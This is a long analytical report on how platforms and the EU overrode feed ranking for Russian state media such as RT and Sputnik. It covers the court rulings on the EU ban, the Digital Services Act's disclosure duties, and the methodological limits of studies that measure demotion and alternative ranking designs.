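The judges agreed that the ban interfered with freedom of expression, so the Council had to justify it. EU law allows such limits if they have a legal basis, leave the core of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest and go no further than necessary. Protothema's *EU Court upholds suspension of RT operation* reports that the judges found the core intact because the ban was temporary. They also found that RT France had actively supported Russia's policy towards Ukraine.

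In assessing necessity, the judges reasoned that banning only selected items on a rolling news channel was unrealistic and that a banner or warning would have had little effect.

**Freedom to run a business.** The judges found this restriction proportionate too, for largely the same reasons.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, RT France lost its claim of discrimination by nationality because it had not identified a group in a similar situation that the EU treated better. That outcome does not settle whether the EU would treat another invading state's media the same way.

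Experiments have since supported the judges' view of warnings, at least for Twitter's small label, which most people overlooked. But proportionality also depends on how much harm the outlets were doing, and the reasoning on that point is more open to criticism. Hoyle and Pijpers consider the ban lawful but argue that the Council should have explained how it balanced the competing rights, because the evidence of harm was unsettled. They would have preferred a narrower measure, and they doubt that international law's prohibition of propaganda for war fits the case well, since the prohibition concerns explicit calls for war and much of RT's output was merely misleading.

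Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Freedom of Expression and the EU's Ban on Russia Today*, call the ban "a dangerous Rubicon crossed". They argue that the judgment raises serious questions about how the court applied European and international principles of free expression.

One of the court's reasons, that the ban was temporary, has also become weaker over time. The ban the judges reviewed was due to expire after five months, but the current extension will bring it to almost five and a half years. It still has an end date, but the Council can keep postponing it for as long as the war and the propaganda continue.

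### Individuals who republish RT

In 2023 a German blog posted videos from RT's German channel four times. Prosecutors charged three people, and a court in Saarbrücken asked the CJEU whether they counted as "operators", the regulation's term for those who must obey the ban. The site was free to read and was funded by donations, which totalled €60,038.65 over sixteen months.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) says yes. The judges gave three reasons:

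- In everyday language, an operator is anyone responsible for making the content available. Another article of the regulation says "economic operators" where it means businesses, and this one does not.
- Exempting unpaid sites would let them spread the banned material freely, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.
- Donations make it harder to trace who is funding a site, and so to detect foreign influence.

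The defence also wanted an exception for isolated posts with a negligible audience. The judges refused, because people could then evade the ban by splitting the material into small pieces.

The ruling went beyond the European Commission's guidance, which had limited the ban to people engaged in a commercial or professional activity. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. Still, an unpaid blogger who read the guidance in 2023 could reasonably have thought the ban did not apply to them.

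German law punishes a breach with three months to five years in prison, and with at least one year if the person acted professionally. The Saarbrücken court must still decide whether the three are guilty, and the donations may matter again if it has to decide whether they acted professionally.

The ruling formally covers people who run websites. Its reasoning could easily extend to someone who posts an RT clip on a public X account, since that person also makes the content available and the size of the audience is irrelevant. The judges worked from the wording, context and purpose of the regulation and did not weigh the defendants' own freedom of expression. *RT France* did not address individuals' freedom of expression either, because it concerned a broadcaster under state control. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the ruling a gross violation of the right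 to information, according to RAPSI's *Решение Суда ЕС по RT грубо нарушает фундаментальные права человека* (2026). Her government blocks the BBC, but that does not resolve the question of individual rights.

### The duty to disclose a demotion

People notice a removal because the page stops working, but they may never find out about a demotion. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires a platform to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The article expressly includes demotion. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis, and the ways to challenge it.

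Twitter had already ended its filters by then, so the duty never applied to them. Complying would have been a large task, because every demoted tweet by an EU user that linked to Russian state media could have required a notice.

The duty requires platforms to notify the person who posted the content, but not the readers who would otherwise have seen it. A separate article requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendations, though this doesn't tell readers which sources a platform has demoted.

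Article 17 also applies only if the platform demoted the content because of a law or its own rules. The platform doesn't have to send a notice when a post ranks low because the model predicts few replies. It is less clear whether a notice is required for a general adjustment that also affects state media, such as a lower weight for all political news. A platform that wanted to avoid explaining its decisions would have a reason to prefer such adjustments.

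### The case for the bans

Supporters of the EU ban argue first that press freedom protects journalists from governments, so a government cannot claim it for an outlet that it directs in support of an invasion. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament on 8 March 2022 that RT and Sputnik were "weapons, in the Kremlin's manipulation ecosystem", as Hoyle and Pijpers quote him. The ban also does not restrict opinions, so anyone in the EU may still argue that NATO provoked the war. Baade, in *The EU’s “Ban” of RT and Sputnik*, likewise concludes that the EU can ban the outlets and still support media freedom.

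Disclosing who runs RT may also not be enough to stop it from influencing people. Hoyle and Pijpers describe two experiments in which RT's material changed Americans' views on foreign policy even when they knew about its links to the Russian government. If that holds in Europe, even a label that everyone noticed would leave much of the effect in place.

Critics can reply that readers also have freedom of expression. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects their right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". It is also uncertain how much the outlets harm readers. In a Swedish survey that Hoyle and Pijpers cite, 7% of people had ever used RT or Sputnik and 2% did so fairly regularly. In an experiment with Dutch, Swedish and Latvian participants, the outlets' stories caused anger and disgust but had few effects on trust. The Council justified the ban by citing a threat to public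 order and security, and brief anger in an experiment is weak evidence of such a threat.

The outlets' small audience supports the critics' case less than it seems to, because it also means that few people lost a source they used, and because Caesmann and colleagues' results suggest that the outlets influenced many Twitter users who never cited them.

### The case against the bans

The most serious objection is that ministers wrote the test, decided which outlets met it and banned them without first going to a court or an independent regulator. They can also renew the ban indefinitely. This objection would apply even if everything the Council said about RT were true. A future Council could use the same powers against an outlet that is merely hostile by calling it foreign-controlled, and judges have already ruled that the Council has broad discretion.

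Defenders of the EU sanctions can point out that they need the agreement of every member state, so no single government can ban a critic across the EU, and that the General Court ruled on RT France's case in under five months. Platforms' voluntary measures had weaker checks. YouTube blocked channels worldwide without a court's involvement, and Twitter removed its filters without telling anyone.

This is a good answer for the ban as it stood in 2022, when it was short and aimed at outlets under state control. It is less convincing for the repeated renewals, and least convincing for prison terms for individuals. Very few Twitter users cited RT or Sputnik, so exempting small, unpaid posts would probably have weakened the ban only slightly. The CJEU's worry about evasion is justified, because many websites copied whole RT articles. But a ban that applied only above a certain amount of material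 or audience size could still cover those sites without threatening someone who shares a single clip.

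## How outcomes were measured and what the measures miss

An override can reduce support for a war only through a series of steps. An outlet posts less or fewer people see its posts, fewer people react, sympathisers write less themselves, and some people may eventually think or act differently. Other factors also affect each step, so a large drop in posts or views may have little effect on what people think or do.

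Twitter and the EU also had different aims. Twitter's management complained of an information imbalance, which is mainly a matter of reach. The Council cited a threat to public order and security, which depends on what people believe and do. A 30% fall in reach would therefore largely meet Twitter's aim, but it would be only indirect evidence that the EU had met its own.

### From posts to conduct

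The table places the main studies in order, from what an override changes most directly to what it changes least directly.

| Outcome | Study | Platform | Design | Window | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published, also engagement | Graphika | Facebook, Instagram | Before-and-after count | Two pairs of single days, 2021–2024 | Russia blocked both platforms in 2022 |
| Reach | Twitter's filter test | Twitter | Platform experiment | Not published | Twitter released one figure |
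| Reach | Reset | Twitter | Before-and-after count | Spring 2023 | Twitter was changing other things too |
| Reach | Balint and colleagues | Outlets' websites | Before-and-after count | Summer 2021, spring 2022 | Visits are estimates with gaps by country |
| Engagement | Aguerri and colleagues | Twitter | Interrupted time series | 9 January – 15 March 2022 | Baseline includes the invasion surge |
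| Engagement | Golovchenko and colleagues | YouTube | Before-and-after count with comparison channels | 40 days each side of 12 March 2022 | Counts comments, not viewers |
| Engagement | Sadeghi and colleagues | Twitter | Before-and-after count | 90 days each side of 20 April 2023 | The filter had already ended |
| What users post | Santos Okholm and colleagues | Facebook groups | Before-and-after count | Three months each side of 2 March 2022 | No groups outside the EU |
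| What users post | Caesmann and colleagues | Twitter | Difference-in-differences | 22 February – 15 March 2022 | Short, with a mostly British comparison group |
| Beliefs | Nassetta and Gross | YouTube clips | Survey experiment | April and July 2020 | One RT clip per experiment |
| Beliefs | Betzer and colleagues | Imitation tweets | Survey experiment | May 2022 | Most people overlooked the tag |
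| Conduct | None | – | – | – | – |

Of these studies, only the experiments that paid people to look at posts measured beliefs, and none measured conduct such as voting, donating or joining a protest. None measured what people thought of the war months after they lost RT from their feeds. The survey about the EU ban covered views on free speech in the EU, not views on Russia.

Hoyle and Šlerka (2024) point out in *Cause for concern* that nobody can know how far a campaign moved opinion without measuring opinion beforehand. Even with that measurement, the effect of what people read is hard to separate from the effect of their existing beliefs, politics and experiences. A campaign can also fail on one subject and succeed on another, so a failure to win sympathy for the invasion would be weak evidence of its effect on domestic disputes.

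The KGB also struggled to measure the effect of its influence operations. Hoyle and Šlerka quote Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who defected, as saying that his superiors could easily count the articles a recruited journalist published but could not tell how much of the growth of Europe's peace movement they had caused. Opinion polls did not settle such questions either. In France, favourable views of the Soviet Union rose from 25% to 35% between 1964 and 1966, while those of the United States fell from 52% in 1964 to 22% in early 1967. Soviet operations may have contributed to these changes, but the Vietnam War did too.

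The studies measure outcomes at different steps, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the overrides. An 80% fall in engagement on Facebook and a 13.6% fall in pro-Russia tweets do not show that Meta's demotion worked six times as well as the EU ban. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, a review of measures against false information from non-state sources. The measures were hard to compare, and it was unclear which worked best.

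### What each design assumes

To estimate an override's effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They can't observe the latter, so they use a substitute, which differs by study design.

Suppose an outlet's posts get 100 retweets a day in the week before a demotion and 150 a day in the week after. These invented figures support three different answers:

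- A before-and-after count gives a rise of 50%.
- If retweets were already climbing, and the trend predicts 200 a day, an interrupted time series gives a fall of 25%.
- If retweets of similar outlets that nobody demoted rose by 80%, the outlet should have reached 180, and a difference-in-differences gives a fall of 17%.

A before-and-after count measures the effect of an override only if nothing else that affects engagement changed. In February and March 2022, the invasion multiplied interest in Russian outlets, turned many readers against them and gave them more to write about, while Russia cut off some of their audience. The war also prompted the overrides, so before-and-after counts from these weeks cannot separate the effect of the measures from that of the war. Counts from quieter periods, such as those around Twitter's labelling of Chinese outlets in 2020 or its removal of the filters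 in 2023, do not span the invasion, but other changes at Twitter still affect them.

An interrupted time series can account for a trend that began before the intervention, but it assumes the trend would have continued. Surges of interest rarely last, so an ordinary return to normal can look like the effect of a label or a filter.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the ban, the affected and unaffected groups would have changed in parallel, though not necessarily at a steady rate. Caesmann and colleagues tested this by treating the EU ban as if it had begun on 25 February, five days early. They found no separate change in the EU after the false date. That makes it less likely that EU and non-EU users were already diverging, but it can't rule out another event that affected only the EU in early March.

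Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of the war. In a survey experiment, they still have to assume that people paid to read a few posts react as they would in their own feeds. A platform experiment avoids that assumption because it takes place in real feeds, but it requires that the two groups not affect each other, which is hard to ensure on a social network.

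### Spillover between users

If Twitter hides a tweet from one user, that user cannot pass it on to anyone, including people in the experiment's unfiltered group. Both groups then see the tweet less often, and comparing them does not measure the drop common to both.

The simple model of sharing used earlier shows how much this could matter. A tweet goes first to N people, and each viewer brings in r more. Suppose Twitter filters a random half of its users, and the filter blocks 30% of the occasions on which one of them would have seen the tweet. Users share across the two halves, so a filtered user is always 30% less likely to see the tweet than an unfiltered one. The experiment reports a 30% fall. If Twitter then filters everybody, the total audience V is

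V = 0.7(N + rV), which gives V = 0.7N / (1 − 0.7r)

The audience falls by 68%, from 5N to about 1.6N, when r = 0.8, and by 35% when r = 0.2. An experimental result of 30% could therefore be far too low for tweets that spread mostly through sharing.

The amplification was probably much closer to the low end. Undoing a 68% fall would take a rise of more than 200%, but Reset found that views rose by only 33% after Twitter removed the filter for everyone. The two figures cover different posts, so the comparison is rough. If Twitter divided tweets instead of users, unfiltered tweets could have taken the places of filtered ones, which would have exaggerated the effect measured in the experiment.

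The estimate of the EU ban's effect has the same problem. British users, who served as the comparison group, saw fewer pro-Russia tweets after the ban if they followed people in France or Germany, and may have written fewer themselves. That would make the estimate too small. If RT focused more on Britain after the ban, the estimate would be too large.

Caesmann and colleagues found that only 7% of users had mentioned an account on the other side of the border before the ban. Excluding these users reduced the estimated fall among EU users from 13.6% to 11.2%. Some of that reduction probably comes from losing the most active users, who are more likely to have mentioned someone abroad at least once. The check also misses anyone who read foreign accounts without mentioning them, which is probably the more common kind of exposure.

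### What engagement counts hide

Most of the outside evidence comes from counts of likes, shares and replies, because these are public. A reply accusing RT of lying counts the same as one thanking it, so engagement can change when support doesn't. Suppose a post gets 80 friendly reactions from the outlet's followers and 20 hostile replies from other people. If a filter hides the post from people who don't follow the outlet, engagement falls by 20%. If a label instead draws 60 more hostile replies, engagement rises by 60%. Support for the outlet is the same in both cases.

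Measures of an account's importance can have the same flaw. Caesmann and colleagues rank accounts by how few steps of retweeting and replying separate them from other users. By this measure, RT and Sputnik together came seventh among 30,672 accounts in the EU conversation before the ban. That is good evidence that they were prominent, but replies attacking RT also brought it closer to the centre of the network.

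Counting only retweets helps somewhat, since people often share what they agree with, but they also share posts to ridicule them. Bradshaw and colleagues read the comments and found that criticism of TRT World rose after YouTube labelled it, which a count of comments could not have shown.

Engagement counts also miss people who believe a post without reacting to it. The EU study suggests this group may matter, since pro-Russia tweets declined mostly among users who had never cited RT or Sputnik. Counting reactions to the outlets' tweets would have left these users out.

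Using engagement to judge these measures has a more basic problem. The argument for overriding the ranking was that predicted engagement is a poor guide to what a feed should show. If that is right, actual engagement is also a poor guide to whether the override did any good. A fall in engagement shows that people reacted less to the outlets, but not that the outlets persuaded fewer people. Similarly, high engagement before the war did not prove that they had persuaded many.

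### Three versions of one study

*Censorship in Democracy* shows how much a result can depend on measurement, because its researchers published three quite different versions about the same event.

| | June 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 775,616, English only | 677,780 in four languages | The same 677,780 |
| Users | 133,276 | 146,633 | The same 146,633 |
| Text measure | Similarity to government tweets | Language model's label | Language model's label |
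| Users tied to RT or Sputnik | Direct contact (3.7%) | Any number of steps away (15%) | Up to two steps away (6.2%) |
| Comparison | EU and non-EU users | EU and non-EU users | The same, plus the triple-difference |
| Headline result | Slant down "63.1%" among direct contacts, fading within two weeks | Pro-Russia tweets down 10.9% per active day | Down 21.7% among connected EU users, 13.6% among all EU users |
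| Other suppliers | The most active may have posted more | No sign of substitution | Frequent posters down 14.5% |

In 2024, Caesmann and colleagues had a language model turn each tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared it with the average of tweets by Russian officials (R) and by Ukrainian officials (U):

slant = (similarity to R + 1) / (similarity to U + 1) − 1

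The scores were rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They measure how closely a tweet's language matches that of Russian or Ukrainian officials, which is not quite the same as the opinion it expresses. Russian officials wrote more often about NATO and Nazis, and Ukrainian officials about invasion and aggression, so a tweet mocking Russia's talk of Nazis could score as fairly pro-Russian.

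The 63.1% fall in slant among users who had interacted with the outlets is much less impressive than it looks. Caesmann and colleagues calculated it by dividing a fall of 0.043 standard deviations by the earlier average of −0.068. But zero on this scale is only the slant of the average tweet, and an earlier average close to zero inflates the percentage. If the earlier average had been −0.01, the same fall would have been 430%. The reported fall for users without direct contact was only 17.3%, but their slant fell by 0.034 standard deviations, almost as much.

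The evidence that the effect faded is also weak. The estimates were −0.050 in the first week and −0.034 in the second, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.025. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is smaller than either standard error. Daily estimates suggest a sharper fade, from −0.11 over the first five days to near zero, but they are all relative to a single day, 1 March.

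For the 2025 version, Caesmann and colleagues switched to labels from GPT-4o-mini. These produce a count that is easier to understand, and a model that processes the whole tweet is more likely to recognise mockery. They checked the labels against the older slant score, which shows that the two automated measures broadly agree but doesn't show how often a human reader would agree with the labels.

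Labelling errors could make the estimated effect too small. Suppose the model catches 80% of pro-Russia tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If pro-Russia tweets fall from 20 to 16 while the number of other tweets stays at 80, the flagged total falls from 20 to 16.8, a drop of 16% instead of 20%. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem. For instance, after 2 March the model may have labelled some complaints about the ban as pro-Russia, and people in the EU had more reason to complain.

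The sample also changed. The researchers added tweets in German, French and Italian, which raised the EU share of users from 39% in the 2024 version to about 61% in the later ones. A German who read RT's German service and tweeted in German was missing from the first version. The 2026 result depends heavily on French users, so adding French tweets plausibly made a difference.

Caesmann and colleagues also applied the old slant score to the new sample and found a fall of 0.099 standard deviations among all users, with no clear fade over two weeks. The new sample therefore probably explains why the fade disappeared better than the new text measure does. The size of the fall is harder to compare, because the 2024 version used a daily average, while the table in the 2026 version calls this outcome "total slant", which may mean a daily sum. If so, the fall would be about 0.047 per tweet, since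 users wrote about 2.1 tweets per active day. That is close to the original estimates of 0.034 and 0.043.

The evidence for replacement suppliers was tentative from the start. In 2024, Caesmann and colleagues counted anyone who had posted or shared even one strongly slanted tweet as a supplier, and warned that the most active group was small. The later versions use people's own pro-Russia tweets and replies, and the 2026 version includes only those who posted them on at least four of eight days. There the pattern is reversed, with the largest falls among the most active. The definition of a supplier, the languages and the text measure all changed, so it is impossible to tell which change reversed the result.

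The estimated effect barely changed between 2025 and 2026. For days when people tweeted about the war, it went from −10.9% to −11.0%, with the same 215,723 observations and two added controls. The 13.6% is larger because it also counts days when people posted nothing. The 21.7% is larger mainly because it covers a smaller group with closer ties to the outlets. Limiting those ties to two steps instead of any number, and adding the controls, raised the group's estimate for days when they tweeted about the war from about 11.6% to 16.3%.

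Other findings changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions, although both used the same tweets. In 2025, Caesmann and colleagues reported that engagement with the most active and popular pro-Russia suppliers fell by 34%, and that pro-Russia tweets covered fewer topics. They took both as signs that suppliers had lost their source of material. The 2026 version reports no statistically significant change in engagement with these suppliers and no change in the number of topics, so the explanation that RT and Sputnik supplied others with ideas is less secure than the finding that pro-Russia tweets declined.

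The ban's estimated effect also depends on whether the statistical model compares percentage changes or changes in the number of tweets. The main results come from a Poisson model, which compares percentage changes. Suppose British users' pro-Russia tweets fall from 20 to 10 a day as interest in the war fades, and EU users' fall from 10 to 5. Both groups' tweets fell by half, so comparing percentages would suggest that the ban had no effect. Comparing numbers of tweets would suggest that the ban increased EU users' output, because their tweets fell by only 5 a day while British users' fell by 10.

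When Caesmann and colleagues used a linear model instead of a Poisson model, the fall of 13.6% shrank to 7.5%, and the active-day fall of 11.0%, the 2025 headline figure, shrank to 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They prefer the Poisson model because most users post no pro-Russia tweets on a given day and a few post a great many. That choice is reasonable, but the 11.0% figure depends on it much more than the 13.6% figure does.

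### Access to platform data

Few teams could now repeat this work. Twitter's free interface for academics let researchers collect up to ten million undeleted tweets a month, dating back to 2006. Twitter closed it in February 2023, while Caesmann and colleagues were still working. They had already limited the data they collected by searching for users in tweets from only nine hours of each day.

The timing was bad for research on demotion because Twitter removed its filters about a month later, at the end of March, giving outsiders their best opportunity to see what the filters had done. Reset, DFRLab and NewsGuard studied the change, but DFRLab had to rely on a monitoring company for its follower counts.

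Much the same happened at Meta, which closed CrowdTangle, the source of Graphika's figures, on 14 August 2024 and banned RT worldwide a month later. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better suited to measuring reach because it includes view counts. But researchers must apply for access, most news organisations do not qualify, and users have to analyse much of the data inside a controlled environment.

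The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU two legal routes to data from the largest platforms. Under one, platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

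Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for private data from platforms, which the regulator can require a platform to provide if it approves them. This route is more promising for the questions left open since 2022. For example, Meta's view counts by country would show how much of the fall on Facebook came from Russia's block. However, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, or if the platform does not have the data, and the records from March 2022 are already more than four years old.

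## Exceptions for named sources compared with changing what the feed optimises

Twitter's filter, Meta's demotion and the EU ban all apply to a list of sources. The ranking model treats every other account as before, so a blogger's copy of RT's war video keeps its full score and may move up once the original is demoted or removed. This may partly explain why comments on the remaining pro-Kremlin YouTube channels doubled after YouTube blocked the larger ones.

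The list also does not change producers' incentives. An influencer who notices that furious replies bring more viewers has the same reason to provoke them whether or not RT is in the feed.

### What operators gain and lose with a list

The main advantage of a list of named sources is speed. Meta announced its worldwide demotion of Russian state media five days after the invasion of Ukraine. A company can change a ranking weight just as quickly, but the change moves posts in every feed, so the company needs longer to measure the effects.

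Outsiders can also check a list. Because Glazunova and colleagues knew which accounts the EU ban was supposed to cover, they could test how well platforms applied it, and RT France could challenge its place on the EU's list in court. This works only if the list is public, and Twitter's was not.

An operator can take a source off the list without changing anything else, which is useful if it listed the source by mistake. But this also makes it easy to drop the whole measure, as Twitter did in 2023.

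A list also needs constant updating. Suppose listed accounts supply 70% of the pro-Kremlin posts people see, and each month 5% of the posts still covered move to unlisted accounts. After a year without updates, the list would cover only 38% (0.70 × 0.95¹²). RT's Spanish service moved faster than that in 2022, promoting a new web address every few weeks.

### A randomised test of a source list

A large experiment on American misinformation gives the best indication of how a source list affects beliefs. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reduced users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. A source went on the list once Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it doing so twice, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a UTS commentary by the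 misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu.

For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70%. They tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media, and none changed measurably. The same was true among the heaviest consumers of these sources, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

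The treatment was small for most people, removing about three of the 250 posts a user saw on Facebook each day. Exposure was very uneven, with 23% of American Facebook accounts receiving nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources, about 13 times as much per account as everyone else. The volunteers' friends still had the posts in their own feeds and could pass on the claims. Twitter's test of its filter had the same spillover problem.

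Rizoiu's main objection is to what the list missed, because the study counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught it twice. Misleading content about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag. He adds that state-backed influence operations rotate their accounts and so stay below the threshold.

That objection applies more to RT's copies and covert helpers than to RT itself, whose main accounts are easy to identify. Another advantage of a state media list is that it doesn't depend on fact-checkers, because an operator can list RT on evidence of who controls it, without judging any of its stories. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States.

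### Lowering the weight on replies

The alternative to making exceptions for named sources is to change how the feed ranks everyone's posts. The studies of such changes involve American users and mostly domestic politics, and none tested the effect on state media in wartime.

One option is to change how much weight the feed gives to replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 715 X users that Stanford described. It also measures how closely the values in the posts people reacted to matched their own, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, averaging between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the reaction and the user's party. Posts they replied to averaged −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans.

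Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that the system then shows them more such posts. The data on replies are limited, because the analysis used 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions would have been replies.

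The table applies X's August 2026 cut in the reply weight, and a larger cut, to the four invented posts used earlier. The other weights are unchanged.

| Post | Reply weight 13.5 | Reply weight 5.0 | Reply weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State outlet's war video | 0.910 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Friend's photo | 0.825 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Newspaper's war report | 0.495 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| Football club's update | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.140 |

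At a weight of 5.0, the state outlet's video ties with the friend's photo, and at 1.0 it falls to second place. A blogger's copy of the video would fall just as far, whereas a source list could not demote it. But the newspaper's report also depended on replies, so it drops from third place to last, and the state outlet's video ranks above it at every weight. The change reduces the reward for starting arguments, but it does not distinguish a state outlet from an independent one.

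### Meta's emergency changes in 2020

Facebook changed its ranking for all users around the 2020 US election, with 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) measured views of links to more than a thousand news sites before, during and after this period. The share of views going to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

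This was a before-and-after comparison, and Meta has not disclosed the timing and effects of most of the measures, so nobody outside Meta can tell which of them worked. The measures were also meant to make untrustworthy sources less visible, so some may have relied on source ratings. In practice, source lists and ranking changes are hard to separate.

Bagchi and colleagues published their analysis to correct a well-known experiment by Guess and colleagues, which had compared Facebook's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content. But the emergency measures may have affected the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days and made the ranked feed look better than usual.

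A rough calculation shows by how much. Let A be the share of untrustworthy content in Facebook's ordinary ranked feed and C the share in the newest-first feed. If the measures cut A by 24% for 51 days, the ranked feed's average was

(40A + 51 × 0.76A) / 91 ≈ 0.87A

Setting this equal to 0.591C gives A ≈ 0.68C, so Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. This assumes that nothing else changed C over the period and that the two studies' different definitions of "untrustworthy" are interchangeable. On these figures, the emergency measures account for only about 9 of the 41 percentage points, so the correction is important but does not overturn the result. The researchers accepted that their findings should not be applied to algorithms outside the study period, Courthouse News reported.

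Meta's measures seem to have reduced exposure across the whole platform, which no experiment on a few thousand volunteers could do, but they lasted only about four months. Bagchi and colleagues cite reporting in which some employees said that Meta revoked the measures for the sake of growth. A change to the ranking can therefore be as easy to drop as a list of named sources, and outsiders may find it harder to notice.

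### Reordering posts by their content

Another approach is to judge each post by its text, whoever wrote it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X without the company's help. They recruited 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 to install a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight signs of hostility towards democracy or the other party, such as support for partisan violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed.

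After a week, people with the altered feed had seen 91% fewer of these posts than the control group. They also felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). A parallel experiment that added hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small, and the researchers measured them only a day after the experiment ended. But both experiments randomly assigned people and altered their own feeds, and the results were consistent.

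The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of liking and reposting. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. People with the less hostile feed spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, but they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see, according to ScienceBlog. A company that sells advertising would therefore probably lose a little revenue by adopting this ranking.

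This method would treat a blogger's copy of an RT article exactly like the original, but it would probably miss much wartime propaganda. A calmly written article alleging that Ukraine staged an atrocity shows few of the eight signs. To catch it, the model would have to judge disputed facts about a war as they emerged, in every language the platform supports. The method also affects far more speech than a list does. It moved an average of 85 posts per user per day, many of which must have been ordinary people's political opinions.

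A feed can also take account of how people post. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, who randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest first. The third demoted people who post extremely often and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

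The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed, and its users said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is too short to know whether they would have stayed.

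A rule demoting accounts that post very often might have covered state media without naming them. The 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts that NewsGuard followed in 2023 averaged about 58 posts a day. But news agencies also post very often, so the rule could easily have demoted their reports on the war too.

### Ranking by what users say they want

If reactions are a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask people directly. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten in Twitter's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

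The table shows how Twitter's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

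Twitter's ranking did slightly better than no ranking at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, but it did worse for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's twenty or so tweets. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than the ones Twitter selected. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

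In wartime, ranking a feed by readers' survey answers could favour propaganda they agree with. Someone who blames NATO for the war might well answer "yes" to RT and "no" to Ukrainian officials. Their feed would then show RT near the top and the officials near the bottom. Engagement ranking might still show this person the officials' posts, if only because they provoke angry replies.

Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without making the feed more one-sided. It would do little about RT in this example, though, because the reader's "yes" to RT would still outrank any post they were indifferent to. All these results come from choosing among about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked. With millions to choose from, a platform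 might find posts from the other side that the reader would welcome.

Survey answers are also a proxy. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a general goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help a platform decide which post to show next, so the platform needs something it can measure. People answer surveys about very few posts, so a model has to predict their answers to the rest, and those predictions can be wrong. Outlets can also adapt to any measure once they know what it rewards. For example, a ministry can write politely if the feed favours a constructive tone.

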